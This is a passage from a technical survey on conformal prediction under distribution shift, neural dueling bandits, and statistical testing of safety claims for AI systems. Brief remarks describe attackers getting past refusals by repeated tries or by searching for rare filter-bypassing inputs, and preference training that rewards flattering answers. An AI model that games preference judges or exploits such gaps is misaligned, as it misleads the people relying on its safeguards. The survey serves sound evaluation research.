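Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how mismatched calibration data affects coverage on MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. With a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models even the median was below it. The medians alone are weak evidence, because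 chance would put nearly half of such results slightly below 90% even without any shift. The large shortfalls are stronger evidence, because the subjects average about 600 questions each, too many for sampling error to explain such gaps.

Coverage can fall much further when data change over time. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight classifiers that predict details of business orders, such as payment terms. They aren't language models, but the conformal guarantee rests on the same premise. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on orders from after July 2020. Coverage fell from 91% to 14% for payment terms and by more than 70 percentage points on two other tasks. Four tasks lost between 8 and 19 points, and one lost 0.1.

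Each calibration set had more than 35,000 orders, so bad luck in sampling can't explain these drops. In a comparison using only pre-pandemic data, the drops were 6 to 143 times smaller. Statistical tests for a change in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they didn't distinguish the ones that would collapse. Two of the three worst classifiers relied mainly on the sales document number, and new orders mostly have new numbers.

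Conformal factuality can also fail when the calibration answers come from another model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B after calibrating on claims from either GPT-4's answers or Qwen's own. With the GPT-4 data, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. But humans had labelled the GPT-4 claims, while an automated judge labelled the Qwen claims, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop.

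In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply, because the confidence scores often didn't distinguish the false claims from the true ones.

### The same questions, with other models' answers in view

Hu and Su calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four-option questions that each model answered alone. They then gave the same models the same kind of questions together with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models disagreed, or agreed on the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

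Coverage of the four models' combined predictions fell much further, from 87% to 47%, on a subgroup of questions about which the models were unsure. Overall coverage was still 76%, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed the size of this loss.

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration and deployment scores are exchangeable, and a language model's scores depend on everything in its prompt. The assumption can therefore fail even when the calibration questions match the deployment questions perfectly, if the deployment prompts also contain other models' answers, search results or a user's opinion that the calibration prompts lacked.

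Escalation offered only partial protection. On questions where the invented conversation changed the combined answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. With Qwen2.5-32B, it did so 71% of the time, even though that model was the largest tested and the most confident when it answered alone.

With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma 2 9B but fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. All the models tested are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the drops may not carry over to those newer models. Hu and Su used invented conversations rather than a working multi-agent system, so their results don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

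### When another model supplies the labels

Conformal factuality requires a judge to decide which calibration claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their theorem allows any judge, including an automated fact checker, but the guarantee then applies to that judge's verdicts. With δ = 0.1, the judge would accept every claim in a filtered answer at least 90% of the time.

To turn this into a guarantee about the truth, a user needs to know how often the judge accepts an answer that contains a false claim. If this happens for at most a share e of filtered answers, the proved floor is

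probability that all claims are true ≥ 1 − δ − e.

If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of claims, independently of one another, and each answer has five claims, then e is about 10% and the floor falls from 90% to about 80%.

Chen and colleagues checked their judge, the small OpenAI model gpt-5-nano, on 200 claims. It agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% of them and with another on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on 73%. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as one student, but these figures don't show how reliable either is. The same judge labelled the test answers, so where the method met its target, the result shows only that the judge accepted the claims.

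Random labelling errors mostly make the system more cautious. Suppose a system's true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, the apparent error rate is 14%, so calibration chooses a stricter threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested this on a model that describes images. With up to 15% of the calibration labels flipped, the true error rate stayed below the target, but the share of withheld output rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026) found similar results for language models that judge which of two responses is better. With 20% of the labels flipped, errors stayed within the limit, but many configurations answered almost nothing.

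These results don't carry over to a judge that errs in one direction. A judge that overlooks half of all errors makes a true error rate of 18% look like 9%, and calibration then accepts a threshold it should reject. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic bias could have this effect. A language model judge could easily be biased in this way, for instance if it shares the misconceptions of the model it checks.

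*Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes methods that correct for bad labels by adjusting the threshold, but they require knowing the probability of each kind of labelling error. Engineers know these probabilities when they add the noise on purpose to protect privacy. When the labels come from a language model judge, somebody has to estimate these probabilities from trusted labels.

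It is safer to use the judge's verdicts as scores and keep the trusted labels for calibration. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges into one probability, then runs conformal prediction on separate labelled data. A bad judge makes the answer sets larger but doesn't affect the proof.

### Reweighting and subgroup thresholds

If the mix of questions changes, a user can reweight the calibration questions to match. In the chatbot example, English falls from 80% to 40% of questions, so each English calibration question gets a weight of 0.5. Swahili rises from 20% to 60%, so each Swahili question gets a weight of 3. These weights are density ratios, which measure how common a question is in deployment relative to the calibration data. Weighted calibration restores the full guarantee if the ratios are correct and the model does as well on each kind of question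 as before, but nobody knows the ratios for ordinary text.

Lin and colleagues estimate them from a batch of unlabelled deployment questions. They convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train a classifier to distinguish deployment questions from calibration questions. Calibration questions that look more like deployment questions get more weight. The exact method also weights the new question itself, and this weight can become so large that the system keeps every option. Lin and colleagues substitute the largest weight of any calibration question and prove that

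coverage ≥ 1 − δ − (average of π₁D₁ + … + πₙDₙ).

Here πᵢ is calibration question i's share of the total weight, and Dᵢ is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if question i and the new question are swapped. The loss is small if questions with similar meanings have similar scores. But nobody can calculate Dᵢ without labelled deployment questions, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable number.

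Measured median coverage rose for all 16 models, with the largest gains where the standard method had fallen furthest short, and the answer sets grew only modestly. However, this kind of reweighting can't repair the failure that Hu and Su found, because the distribution of questions was the same with and without the invented conversation. Every weight is therefore 1, and the threshold doesn't change.

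A separate threshold for each language would guarantee 90% coverage in both, whatever the mix. This requires more data, and the system must know which group each question belongs to. The questions within each group must also still be exchangeable. If a user splits 1,000 calibration questions evenly among ten groups, each group has only 100, and coverage in each again varies with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

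When the group is unknown, Wang and colleagues use a classifier to estimate the probability of each group and weight the calibration data accordingly. One of their theorems requires these probabilities to be exactly right for every question. Another requires them to be right only on average over the deployment questions, but the system must then average them over a batch. Both theorems assume that the deployment questions are a new mix of known groups, so they don't cover questions in a language that was absent from calibration.

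### Online adjustment and recalibration

Online adjustment makes the system more cautious after errors and less cautious after successes. It doesn't require exchangeability, but it does require prompt feedback on whether each answer was correct. It controls only the long-run average error rate. In Lee's study, it recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks. On one of them, the system did so by keeping 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers.

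Kotte had less success with systems that can withhold answers. Kotte ran 16 tests with calibration data from one dataset and questions from another. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of them, whether the threshold was fixed or adjusted online at any of seven speeds. Under gradual change, online adjustment worked much better, reducing the rate of violations from 60% to 4%.

One problem is that the adjustment counts a withheld answer as zero error, so a system that answers a fifth of all questions and gets half of those wrong has an average error of only 10%. The 14 failures may also have a simpler cause. The rule printed in Kotte's paper lowers the confidence threshold when errors are too frequent, which makes the system answer more questions. If the experiments used the rule in that form, we can learn little from them about online adjustment done correctly.

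Recalibrating on data from deployment conditions restores exchangeability. When Hu and Su included the misleading conversations in calibration, overall coverage returned to 90%, and coverage on the vulnerable subgroup rose from 47% to 84%. But the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions. Chen and colleagues also met their target again by adding false claims to the calibration answers in the same proportion as in the test answers, but this left many more answers empty. When they added too few, the method still missed its target. Recalibration assumes that the operator knows the deployment conditions in advance and that they will stay the same, but an attacker can change them.

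Some of this loss of usefulness is unavoidable. Suppose a model gets a share μ of questions wrong, and its operator wants an error rate of at most r among the answers it gives. Even if the system withholds only wrong answers, Kotte shows that it must withhold at least

(μ − r)/(1 − r)

of them all. For one collection of search-engine questions, small open models were wrong about 80% of the time on average, so a 10% limit would require them to withhold at least 78% of their answers. No choice of calibration data or threshold can avoid this, but a more accurate model can.

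Better confidence scores can help under unforeseen shifts, but without a proof. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose among fixed options, under changes such as new topics and reworded options. They set a 10% limit on the error rate among answered questions. A system that answered whenever its conformal set contained a single option exceeded the limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A learned score with a certified threshold exceeded it in 3 to 5. Had the certificate applied, it would have allowed the true error rate to exceed the limit in about 3 of 27 cases on average. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and their method needs a labelled batch from each new setting before it can certify a threshold there.

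## Neural dueling bandits: an exact inverse replaced in learning from preferences

Many of the repairs for conformal prediction need people to label answers, and it is harder to grade an answer on a scale than to say which of two is better. Developers often train chatbots on these comparisons. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that decides which two answers to show a person next. It favours pairs its model is unsure about, and a theorem limits its regret, the total reward it loses. The theorem uses the inverse of a matrix. When a neural network predicts the rewards, this matrix has a row for every weight in the network, so for large networks engineers need a substitute that takes less computation.

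### Two answers at a time

In each round, the algorithm receives a question and several candidate answers, shows two of them to a person and records which one the person prefers. The usual premise is the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer x has a hidden reward f(x), and a person prefers x to x′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(f(x′) − f(x))).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88% of the time.

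Suppose first that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness. The choice then depends only on z, the difference between the two answers' features. The algorithm records the pairs it has shown in the matrix

V = cI + z₁z₁ᵀ + … + zₜzₜᵀ,

where the constant c sets the initial uncertainty. For a new pair with difference z, the squared uncertainty is zᵀV⁻¹z. This is small if earlier pairs differed in similar ways.

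The algorithm in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) first picks the answer with the highest predicted reward. To pick the second answer, it adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each predicted reward and takes the highest total, which favors answers that are promising or unfamiliar. In a variant called Thompson sampling, the algorithm draws a random reward for each answer, with a spread that matches the uncertainty, and picks the highest.

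The regret in one round is the reward of the best answer minus the average reward of the two answers shown. With probability at least 1−δ, the total over T rounds is at most of the order of

(√D/κ + B√c) · √(DT),

ignoring logarithms. D is the effective dimension, which measures roughly in how many directions the possible pairs differ. B limits how complicated the reward function is, and κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve for any pair that can occur.

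If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ can be as low as 0.105. With that value, D = 10, δ = 0.05 and the other constants at 1, the full formula gives a bound of about 270√T. No algorithm can lose more than 2 per round, so the bound only improves on that limit after about 18,000 comparisons.

### A row for every weight

A weighted sum of features can't represent a reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls, so Verma and colleagues use a neural network to predict the reward. In their theory, an answer's features are the network's gradient, which lists how much the predicted reward would change if each weight changed slightly. V therefore has one row and one column for each weight.

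The test network had about 2,800 weights, so the matrix V had about 7.8 million entries, small enough for a computer to invert. For a model with a billion weights, V would need four exabytes at 32 bits per entry.

The uncertainty can still be calculated exactly when comparisons are few. Verma and colleagues point out that it is the variance of a Gaussian process, the kind of model SafeOpt uses. Calculating that variance takes a matrix with one row per comparison instead of one per weight. After 2,000 comparisons, a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix is enough, however large the network is. But the algorithm must also store or recompute a gradient for every past pair. For a billion weights, storing them takes about eight terabytes, which is a lot, but feasible. Conjugate gradients, which CPO uses, are another option, because the user can measure the remaining error.

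### What the diagonal loses

The simplest replacement is to keep only the diagonal of V. Suppose c is 1 and a person has made nine comparisons, in each of which one answer was both longer and more polite by one unit. Every difference is (1, 1), so

V = [[10, 9], [9, 10]].

A new pair might differ by (1, 1) again, or by (1, −1), where one answer is longer but less polite. The table shows the squared uncertainty about each pair and how it changes after 99 such comparisons.

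| Comparisons | New pair differs by | Exact | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (1, 1) | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 9 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |
| 99 | (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 99 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.02 |

The comparisons contain no information about whether people would give up politeness for length, so the exact uncertainty for (1, −1) stays at its initial value of 2. The diagonal shows that each feature varied nine times but not that the two always varied together, so the uncertainty calculated from it for this trade-off is too low.

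This affects which pairs the algorithm shows. If two candidates have the same predicted reward, the exact method picks the one that would reveal something about the trade-off. The diagonal method scores them equally, so it may keep comparing long, polite answers with short, rude ones without ever showing which feature matters.

The proof requires the true difference in reward to lie within a set multiple of the uncertainty. The diagonal breaks this step when it understates the uncertainty. A larger fixed multiplier can't repair it, because the error grows with the number of comparisons. The squared uncertainty is ten times too small after nine comparisons and 100 times too small after 99. For (1, 1), where the diagonal already overstates the uncertainty, a larger multiplier would also waste comparisons. The exact uncertainty never exceeds its initial value, so that value is always a valid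 upper limit, but an algorithm that relied on it would never become more certain as it collected comparisons.

### Last layers, ensembles and dropout

Another replacement computes V only for the last layer of the network and treats the output of the earlier layers as fixed features. V is then small enough to invert exactly, and it still includes the correlations between those features. The error comes from the earlier layers, which keep changing during training.

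Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, prove a regret bound for this method. They also give less weight to comparisons that the network predicts to be close to a coin toss, since these are the noisiest. Without that weighting, the bound is of the order of

d√T + T·d³/m^(1/6),

where d is the number of features, m is the number of neurons in each layer, and a factor for how well the network fits is left out. The second term is the price of treating the earlier layers as fixed. It grows in proportion to T, so it allows a constant loss in every round unless the network is very wide. With five features, d³/m^(1/6) falls below 1 only when m exceeds about 4 trillion.

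An ensemble avoids V. The engineer trains several networks from different starting points and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that approximates Thompson sampling by picking a random member of the ensemble in each round. Even if ten networks were independent draws from the right distribution, the spread of their predictions would typically be wrong by about a quarter. Networks trained on the same comparisons may also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the uncertainty look small.

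Dropout requires only one network. The engineer runs it several times, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. This variation depends on how many neurons the engineer chooses to switch off. Both regret proofs above bound the error in terms of V, so they don't cover ensembles or dropout.

### The width the proofs require

Even with an exact inverse, the theorem of Verma and colleagues applies only to extremely wide networks. Its proof treats the network as a linear function of its weights, which is accurate as long as training barely changes them, and the weights need to change less in a wider network.

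After t comparisons, the largest remaining error is of the order of

m^(−1/6) · t^(7/3),

and the proof needs it to be no larger than a constant. This requires m to be at least of the order of t¹⁴, since 6 × 7/3 = 14. The exponent of 1/6 makes width a very inefficient remedy, because halving the error takes a network 64 times as wide. The published conditions also include the 21st power of the number of layers and an unknown constant.

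Oh, Park and Paik reduced the requirement to T⁶ for their last-layer method. In bandits with numerical rewards, a formula gives the last layer's weights directly and shows that they stay small. No such formula exists for preferences, so Oh, Park and Paik first prove a loose limit on the weights' size, then use the network's width to tighten it. They note that the requirement would fall to T³ if the tighter limit held without further assumptions.

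| Comparisons (T) | Width of order T¹⁴ | Width of order T⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 trillion | 1 million |
| 100 | 10²⁸ | 1 trillion |
| 2,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁶ | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |

If we ignore the other factors, a network with 50 neurons per layer meets the T¹⁴ condition for only one comparison, and a network with 100 neurons per layer meets the T⁶ condition for only two. For ten comparisons, the T¹⁴ condition implies 10²⁸ connections between adjacent layers.

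The original theorem therefore covered no practical neural network, so replacing the inverse in such a network sacrifices no usable guarantee. The replacement sacrifices more when the features are fixed. For example, an engineer might use the output of a finished language model as features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Linear dueling bandits have regret bounds without any width condition, and V is easy to invert with a few thousand features, so using the diagonal would give up those bounds to save a modest amount of computation.

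### What the bandit experiments ran

Verma and colleagues ran their experiments on a network small enough for the full matrix. They give the number of operations for each uncertainty calculation as the square of the number of weights. That is correct for the full matrix, but a diagonal would need only one operation per weight, so their results are not evidence for the diagonal approximation.

The experiments departed from the theorem in other ways. They used gradients at the current weights instead of the initial ones, simplified the penalty on large weights and retrained the network only every 20 rounds. They fixed the uncertainty multiplier at 1, although the formula gives more than 5 for their settings. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, but one of the two test functions was ten times the square of a weighted sum, so rewards could differ by 10 or more. At a difference of 10,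 κ is about 0.00005, and the regret bound is about 2,000 times larger than when κ is 0.105.

The neural algorithms still had lower regret than three linear methods in tests with five features, five options per round and 20 repetitions. This is unsurprising, because a linear model can't represent either test function. The comparison shows that the neural network was useful, but not how much the uncertainty term contributed.

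Oh, Park and Paik compared their last-layer method with the published code of Verma and colleagues. The code for the last-layer method inverts that layer's V in full. It also replaces negative squared uncertainties with zero, though only rounding errors could produce them. Over 2,000 rounds, the last-layer method took 1.7 minutes and had lower regret than the method that used all the weights, which took 49 minutes.

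The lower regret may come from more frequent training rather than from using the last layer, since Oh, Park and Paik trained their network after every round, while Verma and colleagues trained theirs every 20 rounds. The result still shows that an approximation with a smaller V can perform well without meeting its own width condition.

Tests with wider networks suggest that the condition has little to do with practical performance. Oh, Park and Paik ran three versions of their method for 10,000 rounds with 500 and then 1,000 neurons per layer. Doubling the width reduced average regret per round from 0.54 to 0.42 in one version, but raised it from 0.39 to 0.52 in another and from 0.46 to 0.51 in the third.

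More features made the task much harder. In a test with 20 features according to the appendix, or 100 according to the main text, the first version's average regret per round fell from 9.3 after 2,000 rounds to 6.1 after 10,000. This matches the predicted rate according to Oh, Park and Paik, but if total regret had grown with the square root of the number of rounds, the average would have fallen to about 4.2. Total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but faster than the theorem predicts for a sufficiently wide network.

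Sun and colleagues replaced both the network and V with a language model, mostly GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave it the past comparisons and asked for the probability that one option would beat another. For each new comparison, they chose the option with the highest average chance of winning, then the option most likely to beat it. They report small regret on artificial problems. Their selection rule follows Verma and colleagues' Thompson sampling version, but the regret bound doesn't apply because the variation in a language model's answers has no proven relation to its error.

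### Choosing pairs for language models

Human preferences are expensive to collect, so choosing informative pairs could save a lot of work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* using online direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of its own answers after a judge has marked the better one. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions, and used other AI models as judges.

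One method picked pairs at random. The other, an active method, first picked the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. The active method had no consistent advantage. For Qwen3-1.7B, it did about as well as random selection with one judge and worse with two others. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with the active method.

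The active method helped most when training was unstable. With random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points on standard tests after harmlessness training, depending on the judge. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1 points, because the model collapsed in only some runs. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point. The stronger models showed much smaller differences, and Oh, Lee and colleagues recommend against using the active method by default. They acknowledge that they tested only one such method and that much larger models could behave differently.

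These results provide little evidence about uncertainty based on V. The second step chose pairs with a large difference in predicted reward, which are the pairs the model ranks most confidently. *CoAct* (2026) also uses a method from Muldrew and colleagues (2024) as a baseline, but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty. Selection by uncertainty can therefore mean choosing opposite kinds of pairs in different studies.

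Even selecting the pairs with the least certain predictions differs from using V. If two answers are equally good, the correct prediction is 50%, however many comparisons the model was trained on. A rule based on closeness to 50% would keep selecting that pair, whereas zᵀV⁻¹z would shrink as comparisons accumulated and the algorithm would select other pairs.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) does use V, to choose both the question and the pair of answers. It proves that the gap between the learned choice and the best one shrinks as preferences accumulate, but the proof assumes the same width condition as Verma and colleagues. Its experiments use artificial preferences, and it leaves language models to future work. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a selection objective with a proved limit on the number of labels,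 along with a simpler greedy algorithm that relies on an uncertainty heuristic. It is therefore still unknown whether a proved measure of uncertainty would beat random selection for large language models, and the evidence so far gives little reason to compute a poor approximation of one.

### Why low regret is not safety

Like any regret bound, this one allows very bad choices early. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 comparisons could come entirely from the first 50, if each had the maximum loss of 2. The algorithm also shows unfamiliar answers on purpose, because it learns most from them. A dueling bandit has no category of unacceptable answers, whereas SafeOpt tries only settings it classifies as safe. An engineer can filter the candidates first, but any safety guarantee would then have to come from the filter.

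Researchers also use a weaker measure of regret that counts only the better of the two answers shown. A round then has no regret if one answer is the best available, even if the other is dangerous. Oh, Park and Paik recommend averaging the regret of both answers when the worse one can do harm, as in clinical trials, but a good answer can still offset a harmful one in that average.

Zero regret means only that the algorithm chose what people prefer according to the model. If people prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the flattering answer counts as the best choice. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences fit a single scale. If answer A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model implies that A beats C about 84% of the time. No set of rewards can represent people who instead prefer C to A, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

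In experiments by Oh, Lee and colleagues that used a small, weak model, DeBERTa, to judge preferences, some trained models beat their original versions in more than 90% of comparisons, but their scores on standard tests fell by more than 10 percentage points. If a dueling bandit's regret had been measured by DeBERTa's preferences, those models would have counted as a success.

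## How to re-test an approximated guarantee

After an approximation, tests often have to support claims that the proof no longer covers. RandEC's proved detection rate is about 30% and its measured rate is about 90%, so an operator who needs more than 30% depends on the measurement. A measurement's strength as evidence depends on which trials the tester ran, how many, and when the tester decided to stop.

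### Writing down the claim

Suppose a company runs delivery robots with a shield designed to keep the risk of a collision below 1% per trip. The proof needs exact probabilities, but the shield uses estimates from a simulator. The company should first write its claim as a failure rate over a named population, such as "with this version of the software, fewer than 1% of spring delivery trips in this city end in a collision". A 1% risk per trip is a different claim from a 1% risk per step, because small risks per step add up over a trip. The claim should also name the season, because tests in spring don't cover icy roads.

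Next, the company goes through the proof, finds the code for each step, and lists every substitution and premise. The robot's substitutions might include estimated probabilities, a shortened look-ahead and 32-bit arithmetic. One premise might be that the camera never misses a pedestrian. For each entry, the company notes whether an error would make the robot more cautious or less, and what observation would reveal the error.

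### Comparing with the exact method on small cases

Many exact methods are too slow at full size but practical on small problems. An engineer can run full erase-and-check on short prompts, or invert the whole matrix for a small network, and compare the results with those of the approximation. If everything else is the same, any difference comes from the approximation.

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, made such a comparison for neural networks that help to solve puzzles. The search algorithm A* provably finds a shortest solution if its estimate of the remaining moves is never too high. A network's estimates are fast but can be too high. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a square switches it and its neighbours on or off. A three-by-three grid has only 512 positions, so Sahay calculated the fewest moves needed to solve each one.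 A network with ordinary training overestimated this number for 13.5% of positions, and one trained to avoid overestimates never did.

Sahay also reports no overestimates for the ordinary network in a separate test on 10,000 random scrambles. That many scrambles should reach nearly all 512 positions, so this result and the exhaustive check's result can't both be right for the same network. Without the exhaustive check, there would have been no reason to doubt the random test.

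An approximation that agrees with the exact method on small problems may not agree on larger ones. For example, the error of the diagonal shortcut in dueling bandits grows with the number of comparisons. The engineer should compare the two methods at several problem sizes and check whether the error grows. It also helps to compare individual outputs, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

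### How many clean trials a claim needs

The company then tests the robot as deployed, with the same hardware, numerical precision, time limits and fallback rules. Results from research code may not carry over. For example, Szász and colleagues built a network that fails when the numerical precision changes.

If each trip independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that 299 trips all succeed is just under 5% (0.99²⁹⁹). After 299 clean trips, the company can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n clean trials support a failure rate below about 3/n at that confidence level. The table shows how many trials a claim needs at 95% confidence, depending on how many fail.

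| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A claim made at lower confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating trained robot policies, needs about 45 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that existing tests are often large enough for moderate claims. For example, AdvBench's 520 requests exceed the 299 needed for a 1% claim at 95% confidence, though the claim covers only requests of that kind.

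If one of the 299 trips fails, the Clopper–Pearson limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The company can't simply extend the test to 473 trips and use the next column of the table. Under that plan, a robot whose failure rate is exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time, because it gets a second chance after a single failure.

If the company repairs the fault instead, the repaired robot is a new system, so the count starts again. Repeated updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers the worst case, in which every update is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes exceeds one half after 14 updates.

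The paper solves this by dividing a single allowance among all the updates. If the total is 5% and update number r gets 5%/(r(r+1)), a 1% claim requires 766 clean trips for the tenth update and 1,216 for the hundredth. The required number of trips grows slowly, so a company that updates its software often can still run enough of them.

### Different problems, not repeated runs

Suppose the robot always fails on one route in 100, because of a confusing crossing, and never fails on the others. If the company picks one route at random and drives it 299 times, it has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If it drives 30 random routes ten times each, the chance is still 74%. The chance falls to 5% only if it drives 299 independently chosen routes. The safe choice for n in the 3/n rule is therefore the number of independently chosen problems. For the same reason, we learn little about the next function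 from thousands of SafeOpt runs on one function.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, applies this rule. It tested 20 components for false alarms and found none, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting the components separately under different conditions gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that count as descriptive and bases its verdict on the 20 components.

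Published results often don't allow such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. According to the paper, none of these counts should be treated as a number of independent trials.

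In February 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, published a statistical guide. Its announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a larger margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The guide also shows how to separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A draft companion guide, which NIST describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run such tests.

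Repeated runs show how consistent a system is on each problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran harmful prompts 20 times each on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with different random seeds and settings. For about 7.5% of prompts, a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of the 20. With three runs, this fell to 5%. But a majority verdict can be misleading for safety. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority verdict is "refused", but an attacker who can try 20 times will probably get an answer.

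### Looking at the results as they arrive

The betting argument from randomized smoothing lets the company stop testing as soon as the evidence is good enough, without choosing the number of trips in advance. Here the gambler starts with €1 and bets that the failure rate is below 1%. Each clean trip multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the money ever reaches €20 is at most one in 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal guarantee behind this kind of monitoring.

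The company can check the gambler's money after every trip and stop the test once it reaches €20. Without failures this takes 332 trips, 33 more than the fixed test, and each failure adds about 255 trips. The company doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures to allow for.

Some formulas are much less efficient. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that is also valid whenever the tester stops. It adds a margin of

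√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

to the observed failure rate. For a 1% claim with δ = 0.05, this takes about 32,300 clean trials, nearly 100 times as many as the bet. The formula allows for as much random variation as a system that fails half the time would have, although rare failures vary much less.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) uses betting to estimate the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure. Developers can often fix known failures or prepare for them, so new kinds may matter more. At first, most failures are new, and a gambler who starts betting immediately loses nearly everything. The method therefore divides the money among gamblers who start at different times.

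In a test on records of coding agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. This result is modest because only about a fifth of the sessions could have contained a failure. The method also works with a cheap automated judge if testers check some of its verdicts against trusted labels. Using the judge reduced the trusted labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

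### Worst-case claims

Random trials measure how often a system fails on a population of inputs, but a worst-case claim covers every input. If only one in a trillion possible endings to a harmful request gets it past a filter, testing random endings will almost never find it, but an attacker can search for it.

Sahay's work also shows that even a large random sample can miss many overestimates. To correct overestimates that remain after training, Sahay runs the network on 10,000 scrambled puzzles, records the largest overestimate and subtracts it from all later estimates. By the 3/n rule, at most about 0.03% of similar scrambles should have a larger overestimate. But A*'s proof allows no overestimates, and the 2×2 Rubik's Cube has about 3.7 million positions. If all were equally likely, 0.03% would be about 1,100 of them. Sahay describes the result as an empirical check "rather than a universal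 guarantee".

The offset can also miss real overestimates, because Sahay compares the network's estimates with the number of scrambling moves instead of the true distance. Suppose ten random moves produce a position that four moves can solve, and the network estimates seven. The estimate is three too high, but it is below ten, so it doesn't increase the offset. Sahay nevertheless calls this method conservative, and the reported 100% success on the cube relies on the same comparison.

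Planted faults, such as the counterexamples in SoundnessBench, show whether a test would detect a problem. If a test finds all of 30 independently planted faults, it probably misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind. The planted faults should resemble real ones, including in how often the system encounters them. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, how much traffic passed through the altered part predicted results better than how much of the part had changed.

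Testers who know the approximation can also target its weak points. If the method uses the diagonal shortcut, for example, they would choose pairs of answers that differ in a way earlier comparisons never separated. One violation is enough to disprove a worst-case claim. If testers find none, that result can't be turned into a failure rate, because its value as evidence depends on their skill, time and access.

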